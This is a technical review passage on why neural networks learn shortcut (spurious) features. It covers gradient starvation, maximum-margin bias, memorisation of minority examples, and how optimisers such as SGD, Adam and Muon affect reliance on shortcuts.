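Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a continuous supply of new examples and measured how long it took to learn the intended feature almost perfectly. Easier shortcuts generally caused longer delays, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the intended feature slowed learning. The shortcut's reliability didn't affect the delay much until it passed about 80%, when its effect became large. Even at 99% reliability, the network eventually learned the intended feature.

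Part of the explanation is the shortcut's head start. For a shortcut that is a parity of $s$ bits and an intended feature that is a parity of $c$ bits, in an input of $n$ bits, the shortcut's gradient at the start of training is larger by a factor of roughly

$$(2\rho-1)\, n^{(c-s)/2}.$$

The rest is starvation, and here its size is easy to work out. Suppose that one part of the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible and the other part has learned nothing yet. The best output using the shortcut alone is $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$ in favour of its answer, which gives that answer a probability of exactly $\rho$. The slope of the loss is then $1-\rho$ on majority examples and $\rho$ on minority examples. Weighting the two groups by their size gives an average of

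$$\rho(1-\rho) + (1-\rho)\rho = 2\rho(1-\rho).$$

The average would be one half without any correlation, so the correlation reduces the gradient for the intended feature to $4\rho(1-\rho)$ times its normal size.

| Reliability of the shortcut ($\rho$) | Output from the shortcut | Gradient left for the intended feature |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 96% |
| 80% | 1.4 | 64% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 36% |
| 95% | 2.9 | 19% |
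| 99% | 4.6 | 4% |

The majority and minority groups contribute equally to the remaining gradient, so when the shortcut is 99% reliable, one example in a hundred supplies half of it. But the formula declines smoothly, so it doesn't fully account for the sudden increase in delay above 80%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that units devoted to the shortcut are also harder to unlearn when the correlation is strong.

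The network kept the shortcut after learning the intended feature, unless the correlation was weak (around 60%), in which case the shortcut gradually faded. The loss function helps explain why. If $\rho = 0.9$, the best output from the shortcut is 2.2 when the network has learned nothing else, and it falls only to about 1.1 however confident the network becomes about the intended feature. A retained shortcut causes errors only where it outweighs the intended feature, for instance when a bird is hard to make out against the water.

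With staircase functions, the network often learned both features at the same time, so a shortcut can interfere without being learned first. Results were similar for images. When Qiu and colleagues paired photographs of trucks and cars with easier pictures as shortcuts, the harder of these shortcuts did less damage. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were much less affected, probably because they already had useful features for recognising the vehicles.

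### A proof for the exclusive-or problem

The calculation above assumes that the network has already learned the shortcut and not the intended feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that training produces this state by itself, at least in one simple task.

Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label, $y = -x_1x_2$, is the exclusive-or of the first two numbers, so it is $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they are equal. Neither number alone predicts the label. The third number, $x_3$, is the shortcut and equals the label in a fraction $\rho$ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

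The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, each with an outgoing weight $a$ that multiplies its output. SGD trains both layers together on new examples at every step. Earlier work proved that such a network learns the exclusive-or when there is no shortcut.

Training begins with a very short phase in which the sign of each unit's weight on $x_3$ comes to match the sign of its $a$. A unit with a positive $a$ raises the output, so it reduces the loss by responding more strongly when $x_3 = +1$, which requires a positive weight on $x_3$. A unit with a negative $a$ needs a negative weight. About half the units start with the wrong sign, and the gradient pushes their weights on $x_3$ through zero to the right one.

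Once the signs agree, the shortcut grows exponentially. If $w_s$ is a unit's weight on $x_3$, $\theta$ the scale of the starting weights and $\eta$ the learning rate, each step increases $|w_s|$ by an amount proportional to

$$\eta\,(|w_s| + \theta).$$

The weights for the exclusive-or can also grow in proportion to their size, but the term that starts their growth is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithms. Although nothing is suppressing these weights yet, the shortcut has grown so much more by the end of this phase that the network's answer is $x_3$ for almost every input.

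Suppression follows, and takes up most of the training. The network's output is now close to some value $\gamma$ on the correct side for majority examples, and equally far on the wrong side for minority examples. Growth of the exclusive-or weights shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-\gamma}$. Meanwhile the shortcut keeps growing, though more slowly, at a relative rate of about

$$\eta\left(\rho - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}\right).$$

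The fraction in this formula is the network's confidence in the shortcut's answer. The shortcut's weight therefore grows while this confidence is below the shortcut's actual reliability, and the larger that weight grows, the less the network learns about the exclusive-or.

The theorem bounds accuracy after about as many training steps as the network would need to learn the exclusive-or without a shortcut. Accuracy is then at least $1 - d^{-C}$ on majority examples and at most $d^{-C}$ on minority examples, for some large constant $C$, so it tends to 1 and 0 respectively as $d$ grows. Unlike the theory of Pezeshki and colleagues, the proof allows the hidden units to learn new features, because it does not treat the network as a fixed kernel.

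The main limitation is that the minority group's share of the examples must shrink faster than $1/\log d$, because otherwise the shortcut would stop growing during the last phase. The theorem also covers only a limited period of training, so it doesn't rule out the network learning the exclusive-or later. LaBonte and Muthukumar list further restrictions, including a two-layer network, inputs of $\pm1$ and a single shortcut.

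### Delay or permanent failure?

If the minority share stays constant, the shortcut stops growing once the network's confidence in it matches how reliable the shortcut is. Minority examples continue to contribute gradient after that point. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority group, the shortcut's weights rose and then shrank, and several units began to learn the exclusive-or after about 500 steps. Eventually the network classified both groups perfectly. As in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, it kept the shortcut, and different units specialised in the two features.

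LaBonte and Muthukumar don't have a full proof for this case, but they analyse a simplified version with a single unit. Once the shortcut has settled, the exclusive-or weight grows exponentially at the rate

$$2\rho(1-\rho)\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

If this weight starts at 0.01, it takes about 4.7 times as long to overtake the shortcut when the minority share is cut from 10% to 1%, and about 32 times as long when the share is cut to 0.1%. In this simplified model, starvation only delays the intended feature, and the delay is longer when the minority group is smaller.

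Transformers can show a similar delay for a different reason. In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) trained a small transformer on simple code to work out which earlier variable a later line referred to. Early in training, the gradients for variable names stayed small even though the loss was high, and then surged.

Zhao and Du's explanation depends on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weights earlier words or symbols. At first nearly all the attention went to punctuation and keywords, and almost none to the right variable. The gradient for attending to that variable is proportional to the attention it already receives, so the gradient was also close to zero. They too call this gradient starvation, but here the gradient can vanish while the network is still getting the answers wrong.

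A delay can become permanent when data are limited. The networks trained by Qiu and colleagues and by LaBonte and Muthukumar could recover because they received new minority examples at every step. When Qiu and colleagues used a fixed set of examples, many runs on parity tasks with a strong, complex shortcut never learned the intended feature well. A network can memorise the minority examples in a fixed training set, and they too then stop contributing to the gradient. Shah and colleagues' networks seem to have memorised the examples that their noisy linear feature could not classify.

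## Why does the shortcut survive when training error reaches zero?

A network with zero training error labels every training example correctly, including the ones that contradict its shortcut. The intended feature would account for these exceptions, but a network can also memorise each one from details that no other example shares, such as the exact pattern of ripples in one photograph. These details don't help with new examples. Many settings of the weights give zero training error, so researchers have asked which of them gradient descent finds.

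### The maximum-margin solution

Suppose a linear model can classify the whole training set correctly. The margin of example $i$ is $y_i\,w\cdot x_i$, the model's output multiplied by the label. Doubling all the weights doubles every margin and lowers the logistic loss, so the loss has no minimum and the weights grow without limit. Only their direction converges, and the direction alone determines the predicted labels.

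Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin solution. For weights of a given length, this solution keeps the closest training examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. Equivalently, it has the shortest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1:

$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i \ge 1 \ \text{for all } i.$$

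The loss on an example with a large margin $m$ is roughly $e^{-m}$, so an example with a margin of 5 has about 150 times the loss of one with a margin of 10. The examples nearest the boundary therefore dominate the gradient, and gradient descent keeps moving the boundary away from them.

You can think of $\lVert w\rVert^2$ as a penalty on the weights. In the two-cue data of Puli and colleagues, the shortcut is ten times as large as the intended feature. A margin of 1 therefore requires either a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut, with a penalty of 0.01, or a weight of 1 on the intended feature, with a penalty of 1.

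But the shortcut gives the wrong answer on the exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that if the data contain only the shortcut and the intended feature, the maximum-margin solution ignores the shortcut, however reliable it is, as long as some exceptions remain. Any weight on the shortcut lowers the exceptions' margins, and the intended feature would need a larger weight to make up for it. A preference for large margins therefore produces a shortcut only if the model can fit the exceptions in another way that requires less additional weight.

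### Fitting the exceptions with noise

Random noise in the inputs can let a model reach zero training error while still relying on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with two cues, one of them a shortcut that matched the label in 90% of the examples. Each example had 300 input values, nearly all of them noise. In the test set, the shortcut matched the label in only 10% of the examples. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model classified every training example correctly but scored under 40% on the test. It was right on about 90% of the new examples where the shortcut gave the correct label and about 30% of the others.

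Their first theorem gives conditions under which the maximum-margin solution behaves like this. Let $k$ be the number of exceptions among $n$ training examples, and $d$ the number of input values. The theorem applies when $k < n/10$, $d$ is at least a constant times $k\log(3n)$, and the shortcut's size $B$ is more than a constant times $\sqrt{d/k}$. Then, with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$, the shortcut contributes more to the output than the intended feature. On a new exception, the noise contributes zero on average, so the model's accuracy on such examples is no better than guessing.

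The proof constructs a classifier that uses the shortcut for the majority and memorises the exceptions. Its weights on the noise are a multiple of the sum of the exceptions' noise values $\delta_i$, each multiplied by its label:

$$w_\delta = \gamma \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{exceptions}} y_i\,\delta_i.$$

This raises an exception's margin by about $\gamma d$, because the sum includes that example's own noise. For a majority example, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, leaving a change of around $\gamma\sqrt{kd}$. When $d$ is much larger than $k$, the model can correct the exceptions with little effect on the majority examples.

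If the shortcut gives majority examples a margin of 1, it gives exceptions a margin of $-1$, and the noise must add 2. This requires $\gamma \approx 2/d$, so the total cost is about

$$\lVert w \rVert^2 \approx \frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}.$$

With $B = 10$, 100 exceptions and 10,000 input values, using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions has a cost of 0.05, compared with 1 for using the intended feature alone. A classifier that relies mainly on the intended feature could also lower its cost by using noise, but it would have to memorise majority examples too. If the training set has more than 1,000 examples, any such classifier has a cost above about 0.07 by the proof, ignoring random fluctuations.

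The theorem explains the experiment less well than it seems to. With 100 exceptions and only 300 input values, the same formula gives about 1.34, which is higher than the value for using the intended feature alone. The constants in the published proof would require over four billion input values for a dataset of this size. These constants are probably much larger than necessary, but the model may also have been far from the maximum-margin solution when training stopped.

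A two-layer network failed in the same way as the linear model. Trained on 3,000 examples of 100 numbers each, it reached perfect training accuracy but scored under 40% on the test. Weight decay helped only a little. In a version with 800 input values, the best weight-decay penalty raised a linear model's test accuracy to about 50%, and stronger penalties reduced it. Puli and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on the weights favours the shortcut because the shortcut needs the smallest weight.

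In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested the role of noise more directly by training on similar data with and without it. In both cases, the model learned the shortcut first. Without noise, it could not memorise the exceptions, so it went on to learn the intended feature and classified new exceptions correctly. With noise, it memorised the exceptions and the training loss fell to zero, leaving no error to drive it to learn the intended feature.

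Memorisation is not always harmful. Bayat and colleagues also trained models to predict a number from one informative input and many noisy ones, after adding random errors to the training targets. When the noisy inputs were weak, the model learned the correct relationship and memorised only the errors. When the noisy inputs were ten times as strong, it learned only part of the relationship and used them to fit much of the rest.

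### Does the model need to be large?

Puli and colleagues prove that a linear model can fail even when it has fewer weights than training examples, although researchers have often blamed shortcuts on over-parameterisation. An over-parameterised model is larger than it needs to be to reach zero training error, so it has plenty of capacity to memorise. Puli and colleagues' formula for the difficulty of memorising suggests why a smaller model can fail too, since the difficulty depends on the number of input values per exception ($d/k$), not per training example. However, the proof's constants limit this result to datasets in which fewer than one example in 100 million is an exception.

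Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that model size matters a great deal under a common training method that weights the loss so that each group counts equally. They varied model size by training ResNet-10 networks of different widths on CelebA, and linear classifiers with between 1 and 10,000 random features on Waterbirds and a synthetic dataset.

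| Dataset | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, large models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | About 55% |

Average error, by contrast, fell as the models grew. A small model can't memorise the minority groups, and the weighting makes errors on them add more to the loss, so it has to learn features that work for every group. A large model can fit those groups by memorising them. The weighting then has little effect, at least in linear models, because the maximum-margin solution depends on which examples are in the training set and not on how heavily each one is weighted.

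When the groups were not reweighted, worst-group error was high at every model size. Without reweighting, even a small model can misclassify the minority groups with little increase in its average loss.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the behaviour of large models as a preference for memorising as few examples as possible. In their theory, the intended feature is noisy, so a model that relies on it must memorise a fixed fraction of all the training examples. A model that relies on a cleaner shortcut has to memorise only the minority. The squared length of its weights is at most

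$$\gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples, $\sigma^2$ measures the size of the noise inputs, and the $\gamma$s are constants. For a model that uses only the intended feature, the squared length is at least $\gamma_3\, n/\sigma^2$. When the minority is small enough, the shortcut is cheaper.

They prove that under these conditions, when at most one example in 2,001 comes from a minority group, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. A small model trained on reweighted groups can keep it below one quarter. In simulations with balanced groups, larger models did better than smaller ones even on the worst group.

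The intended feature is noisy here, so the shortcut also adds information about the label. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off, in which relying on a spurious feature can reduce ordinary test loss. In Puli and colleagues' data, the intended feature predicts the label perfectly, so the shortcut's only advantage is that it needs a smaller weight.

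The two accounts therefore disagree less about model size than they appear to. Both predict that training favours a shortcut more when the exceptions are easier to memorise, and in both, extra dimensions make memorising easier. Puli and colleagues add that a model can be small relative to the whole training set and still have enough dimensions to memorise the few exceptions.

### Geometric and statistical skew

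Nagarajan and colleagues identify two ways a linear model can come to rely on a shortcut even when the intended features predict the label perfectly. They call these geometric and statistical skew. Geometric skew affects the maximum-margin solution, while statistical skew affects how long gradient descent takes to reach it.

Geometric skew arises because fitting a larger dataset takes weights with a larger norm. When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin classifiers to handwritten digits, the norm grew as they added examples, probably because larger samples contain more hard cases. Fitting only the minority examples, where the shortcut fails, therefore takes a smaller norm than fitting the whole dataset. A model can keep the norm down by using the shortcut for the majority and using the intended features only as much as it needs to classify the minority.

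Let $r$ be the length of the weights needed to classify the minority from the intended features, divided by the length needed for the whole training set. If the shortcut takes the values $\pm1$, its weight $w_s$ in the maximum-margin solution satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r = 0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified. As the minority grows, $r$ approaches 1 and the upper limit on the shortcut's weight approaches zero.

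Here the model can fit the exceptions using properties of the digits that separate a few examples but not the whole dataset, so it doesn't have to memorise them using irrelevant noise.

A similar failure can occur without an obvious shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues gave most of their photographs of cats and dogs a blue tint and the rest a green one, with no correlation between the tint and the animal. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points when every test image had the green tint. They traced the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

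Statistical skew can occur even in the simple case with two features and no noise, where the maximum-margin solution ignores the shortcut. Let $a$ be the intended feature's contribution to the margin and $s$ the shortcut's, which is positive for majority examples and negative for exceptions. If the shortcut is right in a fraction $p$ of the examples, the exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss at large margins, is

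$$p\,e^{-(a+s)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(a-s)}.$$

For any given $a$, this is lowest when

$$s = \tfrac12 \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

or about 1.1 when $p = 0.9$, the same limit that helps explain why the networks trained by Qiu and colleagues kept their shortcuts. The shortcut's relative influence declines only because $a$ keeps growing, and $a$ grows roughly as the logarithm of the training time. Going from $a = 10$ to $a = 20$, which halves the shortcut's relative influence, takes about 22,000 times as long.

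Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the same slow decline occurs in a wider class of tasks, and that it is slower when the correlation is stronger. In the two-feature case, the shortcut causes no errors once $a$ exceeds $s$, unless the shortcut's size later increases. Slow convergence may also help explain why Puli and colleagues' linear model still failed after 50,000 passes.

To isolate this effect in deep networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They duplicated the matching images until there were ten for every contradicting one. Duplicates don't change the maximum-margin solution, so any extra reliance on the cue must come from how training proceeds. A fully connected network trained on digits and a ResNet trained on small photographs both became more vulnerable to changes in the cue.

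Puli and colleagues object that a positive weight on the shortcut doesn't by itself mean a model fails. They describe a linear model with such a weight that still scores 100% on a test with the cue reversed. The theorem on geometric skew shows that the maximum-margin solution uses the shortcut, but whether this causes errors also depends on the other weights and on the test data.

### Training for equal margins

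If training for large margins favours the shortcut, training for equal margins might not. An intended feature that predicts the label perfectly can give every training example the same margin. A shortcut can't, because it raises the margins of most examples and lowers those of the exceptions.

Puli and colleagues prove that if a linear model gives every training example in their two-cue data the same positive margin, it uses only the intended feature, provided there are more examples than input dimensions. Any weight on the shortcut would affect the margins unevenly, and the noise would have to cancel that effect exactly on every example. This has zero probability when there are more examples than noise dimensions. The guarantee no longer holds when there are more input dimensions than examples.

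They tested four loss functions that encourage equal margins by discouraging large ones:

- One adds a penalty on the squared output. This is the spectral decoupling that Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed as a remedy for gradient starvation.
- Another adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the squared output.
- A "damped" loss multiplies the margin $m$ by a factor that shrinks as $m$ grows, so the loss is lowest at a margin of about $1.28\,T$, where $T$ is a setting.
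- A "stitched" loss equals the logistic loss up to a margin $u$, then treats any larger margin $m$ as if it were $2u - m$.

On the two-cue data, a linear model trained with the squared penalty scored 100% on the reversed test. Equal margins explain this success. Puli and colleagues argue that gradient starvation can't, because the theory behind it assumes that any two training examples are nearly perpendicular, while two examples here with the same label and shortcut have an inner product of about 101 before noise.

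They also trained deep networks on three standard datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs.

| Loss | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Squared penalty | 80.5% | 81.4% | 69.9% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.4% |
| Damped | 78.6% | 79.4% | 69.6% |
| Stitched | 75.9% | 81.1% | 67.8% |

The researchers chose the settings for these runs using validation data with group labels. When they used only class labels, all four losses still beat ordinary training on every dataset, and the improvement on CelebA was larger. But each class had its own settings, as in the earlier CelebA test of the squared penalty, and this may account for some of the gain.

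Ordinary training could also do much better with the right settings. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay moved worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. The best model came from the 13th pass through the data in a run with large values of both, and its loss was about 0.4 on both the majority and minority groups. Puli and colleagues think that such settings make training unstable enough to keep the margins from growing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also links large learning rates to less reliance on shortcuts, but it focuses on the gradients from minority examples that the network misclassifies.

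Lim and colleagues (2026) reply that large margins can't be the only cause, because a shortcut can survive when training controls the margins. They prove that as the squared penalty becomes very strong, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one it would learn from squared error. In their clustered data, that boundary still leans towards the majority clusters. A two-layer network trained on four clusters behaved the same way when they raised the penalty from 0.1 to 1.

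This doesn't contradict the theorem on equal margins, because the data differ. In the two-cue data, the intended feature has no noise, so a model can reach zero squared error using that feature alone. In Lim and colleagues' data, examples vary within each cluster, so no linear model gives them all the same margin, and the best fit depends on how common each cluster is. Controlling margins removes one reason to use a shortcut, but a shortcut still has a statistical advantage when the intended feature is noisy.

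### From linear models to deep networks

*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that the maximum-margin theorem extends from simple linear models to deep linear networks trained with exponential loss. According to *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the weights by a number scales the output by a power of that number. In their experiments on digits and small photographs, the margins, adjusted for weight size, kept growing after training error reached zero.

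These results make it plausible that deep networks also favour large margins, but don't show that this leads them to shortcuts. In a linear model, you can calculate how much weight each feature needs, but a deep network learns its features during training, so it's hard to tell in advance whether the bird or the background needs less weight. The theorem also assumes that training continues indefinitely without a weight penalty, whereas developers often stop early or use weight decay.

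Researchers have more direct evidence that deep networks memorise exceptions. Bayat and colleagues estimated, for each Waterbirds training image, how much the model's confidence in the correct label would fall if that image were left out of training. A large fall suggests that the model memorised the image, since training on the other images wasn't enough to predict its label. The estimated falls were larger for the minority groups, such as waterbirds on land.

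In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for where a network stores what it has memorised. In a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, they switched off the one to three channels with the largest gradients or weights. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points in the minority groups but by no more than about 2 in the majority groups. Accuracy on new minority images remained relatively stable, as expected if those channels hold details of particular training images.

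*FairDropout* (2025) notes that early studies found memorisation mainly in the later layers, while more recent work suggests that it can occur at any depth.

The ResNet-50 had not reached zero training error, however. It correctly classified only 47.8% of the training images of landbirds on water and 69.6% of those of waterbirds on land. On new images from the same groups it scored 35.7% and 57.0%. Memorisation can account for the gap between training and test accuracy, but not for the network's errors on exceptions it had trained on.

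## Is gradient descent the cause, or the architecture and the optimiser?

Almost all the networks known to use shortcuts were trained with gradients, so the shortcuts alone don't show that gradients cause them. The four possible causes are the gradient procedure itself, the optimiser's update rule, the architecture and the loss. The update rule turns each gradient into a step. The architecture determines which functions the weights can produce and how many settings of the weights produce each one. The loss probably contributes, since Puli and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy by changing it.

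### How the update rule changes a step

In plain gradient descent, a weight with eight times the gradient of another moves eight times as far. Adam, long the default optimiser for deep networks, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first step, only the gradient's sign remains, so every weight moves by the same amount. Theorists often study sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign at every step.

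The two-cue model shows how this affects a shortcut. After one step of gradient descent from zero weights, a shortcut of size $B$ and reliability $\rho$ contributes $B^2(2\rho-1)$ times as much to the output as the intended feature, which has size 1. After one step of sign descent, both weights have moved equally, so the ratio is $B$. Gradient descent therefore gives the shortcut a larger share than sign descent does when

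$$B > \frac{1}{2\rho-1},$$

which is 1.25 for $\rho = 0.9$.

| Size of the shortcut ($B$) | Shortcut's contribution relative to the intended feature's, gradient descent | The same, sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 |

Sign descent reduces the advantage of a strong shortcut but gives a weak one more influence. The size of the first step also doesn't depend on reliability, so it is the same for a shortcut that is right 60% of the time as for one that is always right. In a finite sample, sign descent also moves the weight of every noise input by a full step, in a direction determined by chance correlations.

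Muon, which *To Use or not to Use Muon* lists among the new default optimisers, applies a similar idea to whole weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of separate directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Muon adjusts each update so that its non-zero singular values are roughly equal.

In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent takes time proportional to $1/s$ to learn a component of strength $s$, so it learns a component four times as strong in a quarter of the time. An idealised version of Muon learns all components at the same rate and finishes each after a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$, so it learns the weaker of those two components in half the time the stronger one takes.

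### Does Adam avoid shortcuts?

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with Adam on points that form three clusters in a plane. One class has a single cluster on the left, and the other has two clusters on the right, one above the other. The most accurate boundary bends around the single cluster, but a straight vertical line is nearly as accurate.

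They proved that gradient descent turns every hidden unit of a two-layer ReLU network towards the horizontal axis, which produces the straight boundary. The vertical coordinate averages zero in both classes, like the 3-slab features that Shah and colleagues' networks were slow to learn. Under sign descent, any non-zero vertical part of the gradient produces a full-sized step, so some units end up pointing along the diagonals and the boundary bends.

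The proofs assume unlimited data and a linear loss, whose constant slope means that examples never stop contributing to the gradient. Gradient starvation therefore can't explain the straight boundary here. When Vasudeva and colleagues used the full Adam algorithm, cross-entropy loss and finite samples, the boundary still bent, but test accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. Both coordinates also provide real evidence about the label, so the result concerns simplicity rather than shortcuts.

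Their other experiments did include shortcuts. In one, a two-layer network had to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos. The zeros had a red patch in the corner, and the ones and twos had a green patch. When the team swapped the colours in the test images, the network scored 66.6% after training with SGD and 86% after training with Adam.

Another experiment used the staircase functions of Qiu and colleagues, with a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. This is one of the fairer comparisons of SGD and Adam, because the team tried a range of learning rates for both. To measure what the hidden layers had learned, they retrained the last layer to predict each feature and calculated the correlation with its true value. They repeated this for four ways of choosing the starting weights. For the intended feature, the correlations were between 0.51 and 0.81 with SGD and between 0.94 and 0.96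 with Adam. For the shortcut, they were between 0.49 and 0.95 with SGD and between 0.20 and 0.36 with Adam. In the training curves, both networks learned the shortcut early, but the one trained with Adam soon lost most of it.

The results on standard benchmarks are less clear. The averages in this table count each group equally.

| Dataset | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam | Average, SGD | Average, Adam |
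|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0% | 73.4% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| CelebA | 67.6% | 68.2% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| MultiNLI | 54.4% | 67.2% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| CivilComments | 43.7% | 69.6% | 73.0% | 83.7% |

On the two image datasets, the differences between optimisers are no larger than the variation between runs. The differences on text are large, but on CivilComments the average is also nearly 11 points lower with SGD, so SGD may simply have trained that model badly. MultiNLI gives better evidence because its averages are close.

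Tuning could still explain some of the gap. The team used a single learning rate for SGD on the text datasets and tried two for Adam. Puli and colleagues found on CelebA that such settings can greatly affect worst-group accuracy.

### When plain SGD does better

*To Use or not to Use Muon* reports the opposite result. Each training image showed a handwritten digit and one bright pixel whose position also identified the digit, so either cue was enough to classify the image. The researchers trained a small convolutional network and tested it on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated a different digit.

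When the digit and the pixel conflicted at the default brightness, the network trained with SGD followed the digit more often, while the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. SGD also followed the digit more often than Adam did. As the pixel got brighter, SGD lost its lead and Muon did better. This matches the two-cue model, where gradient descent favours the stronger feature more than sign descent does, whichever feature that is.

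The brightness comparison uses the highest accuracy each network reached during training, measured on images without the pixel. A developer who didn't know about the shortcut could not pick that moment to stop. At the default brightness, however, SGD's preference for the digit persisted through a run of 100 epochs, so it did not depend on stopping early. The reversal also appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel.

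With either optimiser, a simple classifier trained on the last hidden layer could recover both the digit and the pixel perfectly. The networks had therefore learned both features but differed in how much each one influenced the output.

The two studies may disagree about Adam because their shortcuts differed in strength. Vasudeva and colleagues used a coloured patch of four pixels, and in both studies SGD did worse with the stronger shortcut. But Vasudeva and colleagues also used a different architecture and stopped training at a fixed loss, so shortcut strength may not fully explain the disagreement. Either way, neither SGD nor the newer optimisers are safer in general.

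The effect of the optimiser can also depend on the loss and the architecture. In another experiment from the Muon study, researchers trained a small transformer to step around a circle of eight numbers, using steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and then tested it on steps of −2. It succeeded after training with SGD but not with Muon. SGD's advantage disappeared when they replaced squared error with cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation, or added fully connected layers after the attention layers. All three are standard in language models. The task tests whether a network finds a shared rule, so the result is only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

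### Why an earlier test found no difference

Pezeshki and colleagues reported that changing the optimiser did not restore the curved boundary between their two crescents. Vasudeva and colleagues' results on MNIST-CIFAR, whose images pair a digit with a vehicle, may explain why. They made the digit match the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, while the vehicle always matched. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-18 before and after retraining its last layer on balanced groups.

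| Digit's reliability | SGD | Adam | SGD, last layer retrained | Adam, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.8% | 14.2% | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| 99% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 60.4% | 71.4% |

At 99%, the optimiser has almost no visible effect on the networks' answers. Retraining the last layer shows that the hidden layers still differ, because it recovers more information about the vehicles from the network trained with Adam.

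In the crescents, the easy feature separated the classes perfectly, which may have left even less room for an effect on the output. But perfect reliability can't be the full explanation, because the coloured patch also predicted the class perfectly and Adam still did better. The intended feature in the patch task may have been easy enough to compete with the patch, since zeros are easy to tell from ones and twos. A direct test would have to vary both the optimiser and the difficulty of the intended feature.

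Gradient descent can learn to use the vehicles even when the digit perfectly predicts the label. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a network on the original MNIST-CIFAR images and recorded the strongest directions in each of its weight matrices. He then trained a new network from scratch, removing those directions from every gradient. Repeating this process produced networks that used the vehicles. The architecture and the data therefore don't make the digit shortcut unavoidable, at least in small networks, though the method failed on larger ones.

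### Do networks favour simple functions before training?

Researchers usually attribute the success of large networks on new data to an implicit bias of gradient-based training. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes this bias as a preference for solutions that generalise well, among the many that fit the training set. Others argue that much of the preference comes from the architecture, because most weight settings that fit the data already produce simple functions.

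In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) credit Valle-Pérez and colleagues with early evidence for this view. Valle-Pérez and colleagues showed in 2019 that drawing weights uniformly at random produces some functions more often than others. In 2021, Mingard and colleagues analysed SGD as a form of Bayesian sampling, in which training resembles a random draw from the networks that fit the data.

Madhow and Wang explain the preference by counting weight settings. A large ReLU network needs only some of its units to reproduce a small one, and many settings of the other units make no difference. A function that fits in a small network therefore takes up a larger share of the possible weights than one that needs a large network.

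They prove a result about a network of width $W$ and depth $D$ whose weights come from a uniform random draw among all those that fit $n$ training examples. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can also explain the labels, then with high probability the large network's error on new examples is at most of order

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. This selection rule has no preference for simple functions, so the preference must come from the architecture.

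The theorem concerns error on examples from the same source as the training data, which limits what it can establish about shortcuts. If the shortcut and the intended feature both predict every label, a network can have zero error using either. The counting argument suggests that random draws would then favour whichever rule a smaller network can implement, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

If the shortcut has exceptions, the theorem does limit how many of them the network gets wrong. When 5% of examples are exceptions, a network with an overall error of 1% gets at most 20% of them wrong. But for a network 100 units wide and 10 layers deep, and a small network 10 units wide and 3 layers deep, the theorem guarantees an error of 1% only with about 3 million examples, hundreds of times as many as Waterbirds has.

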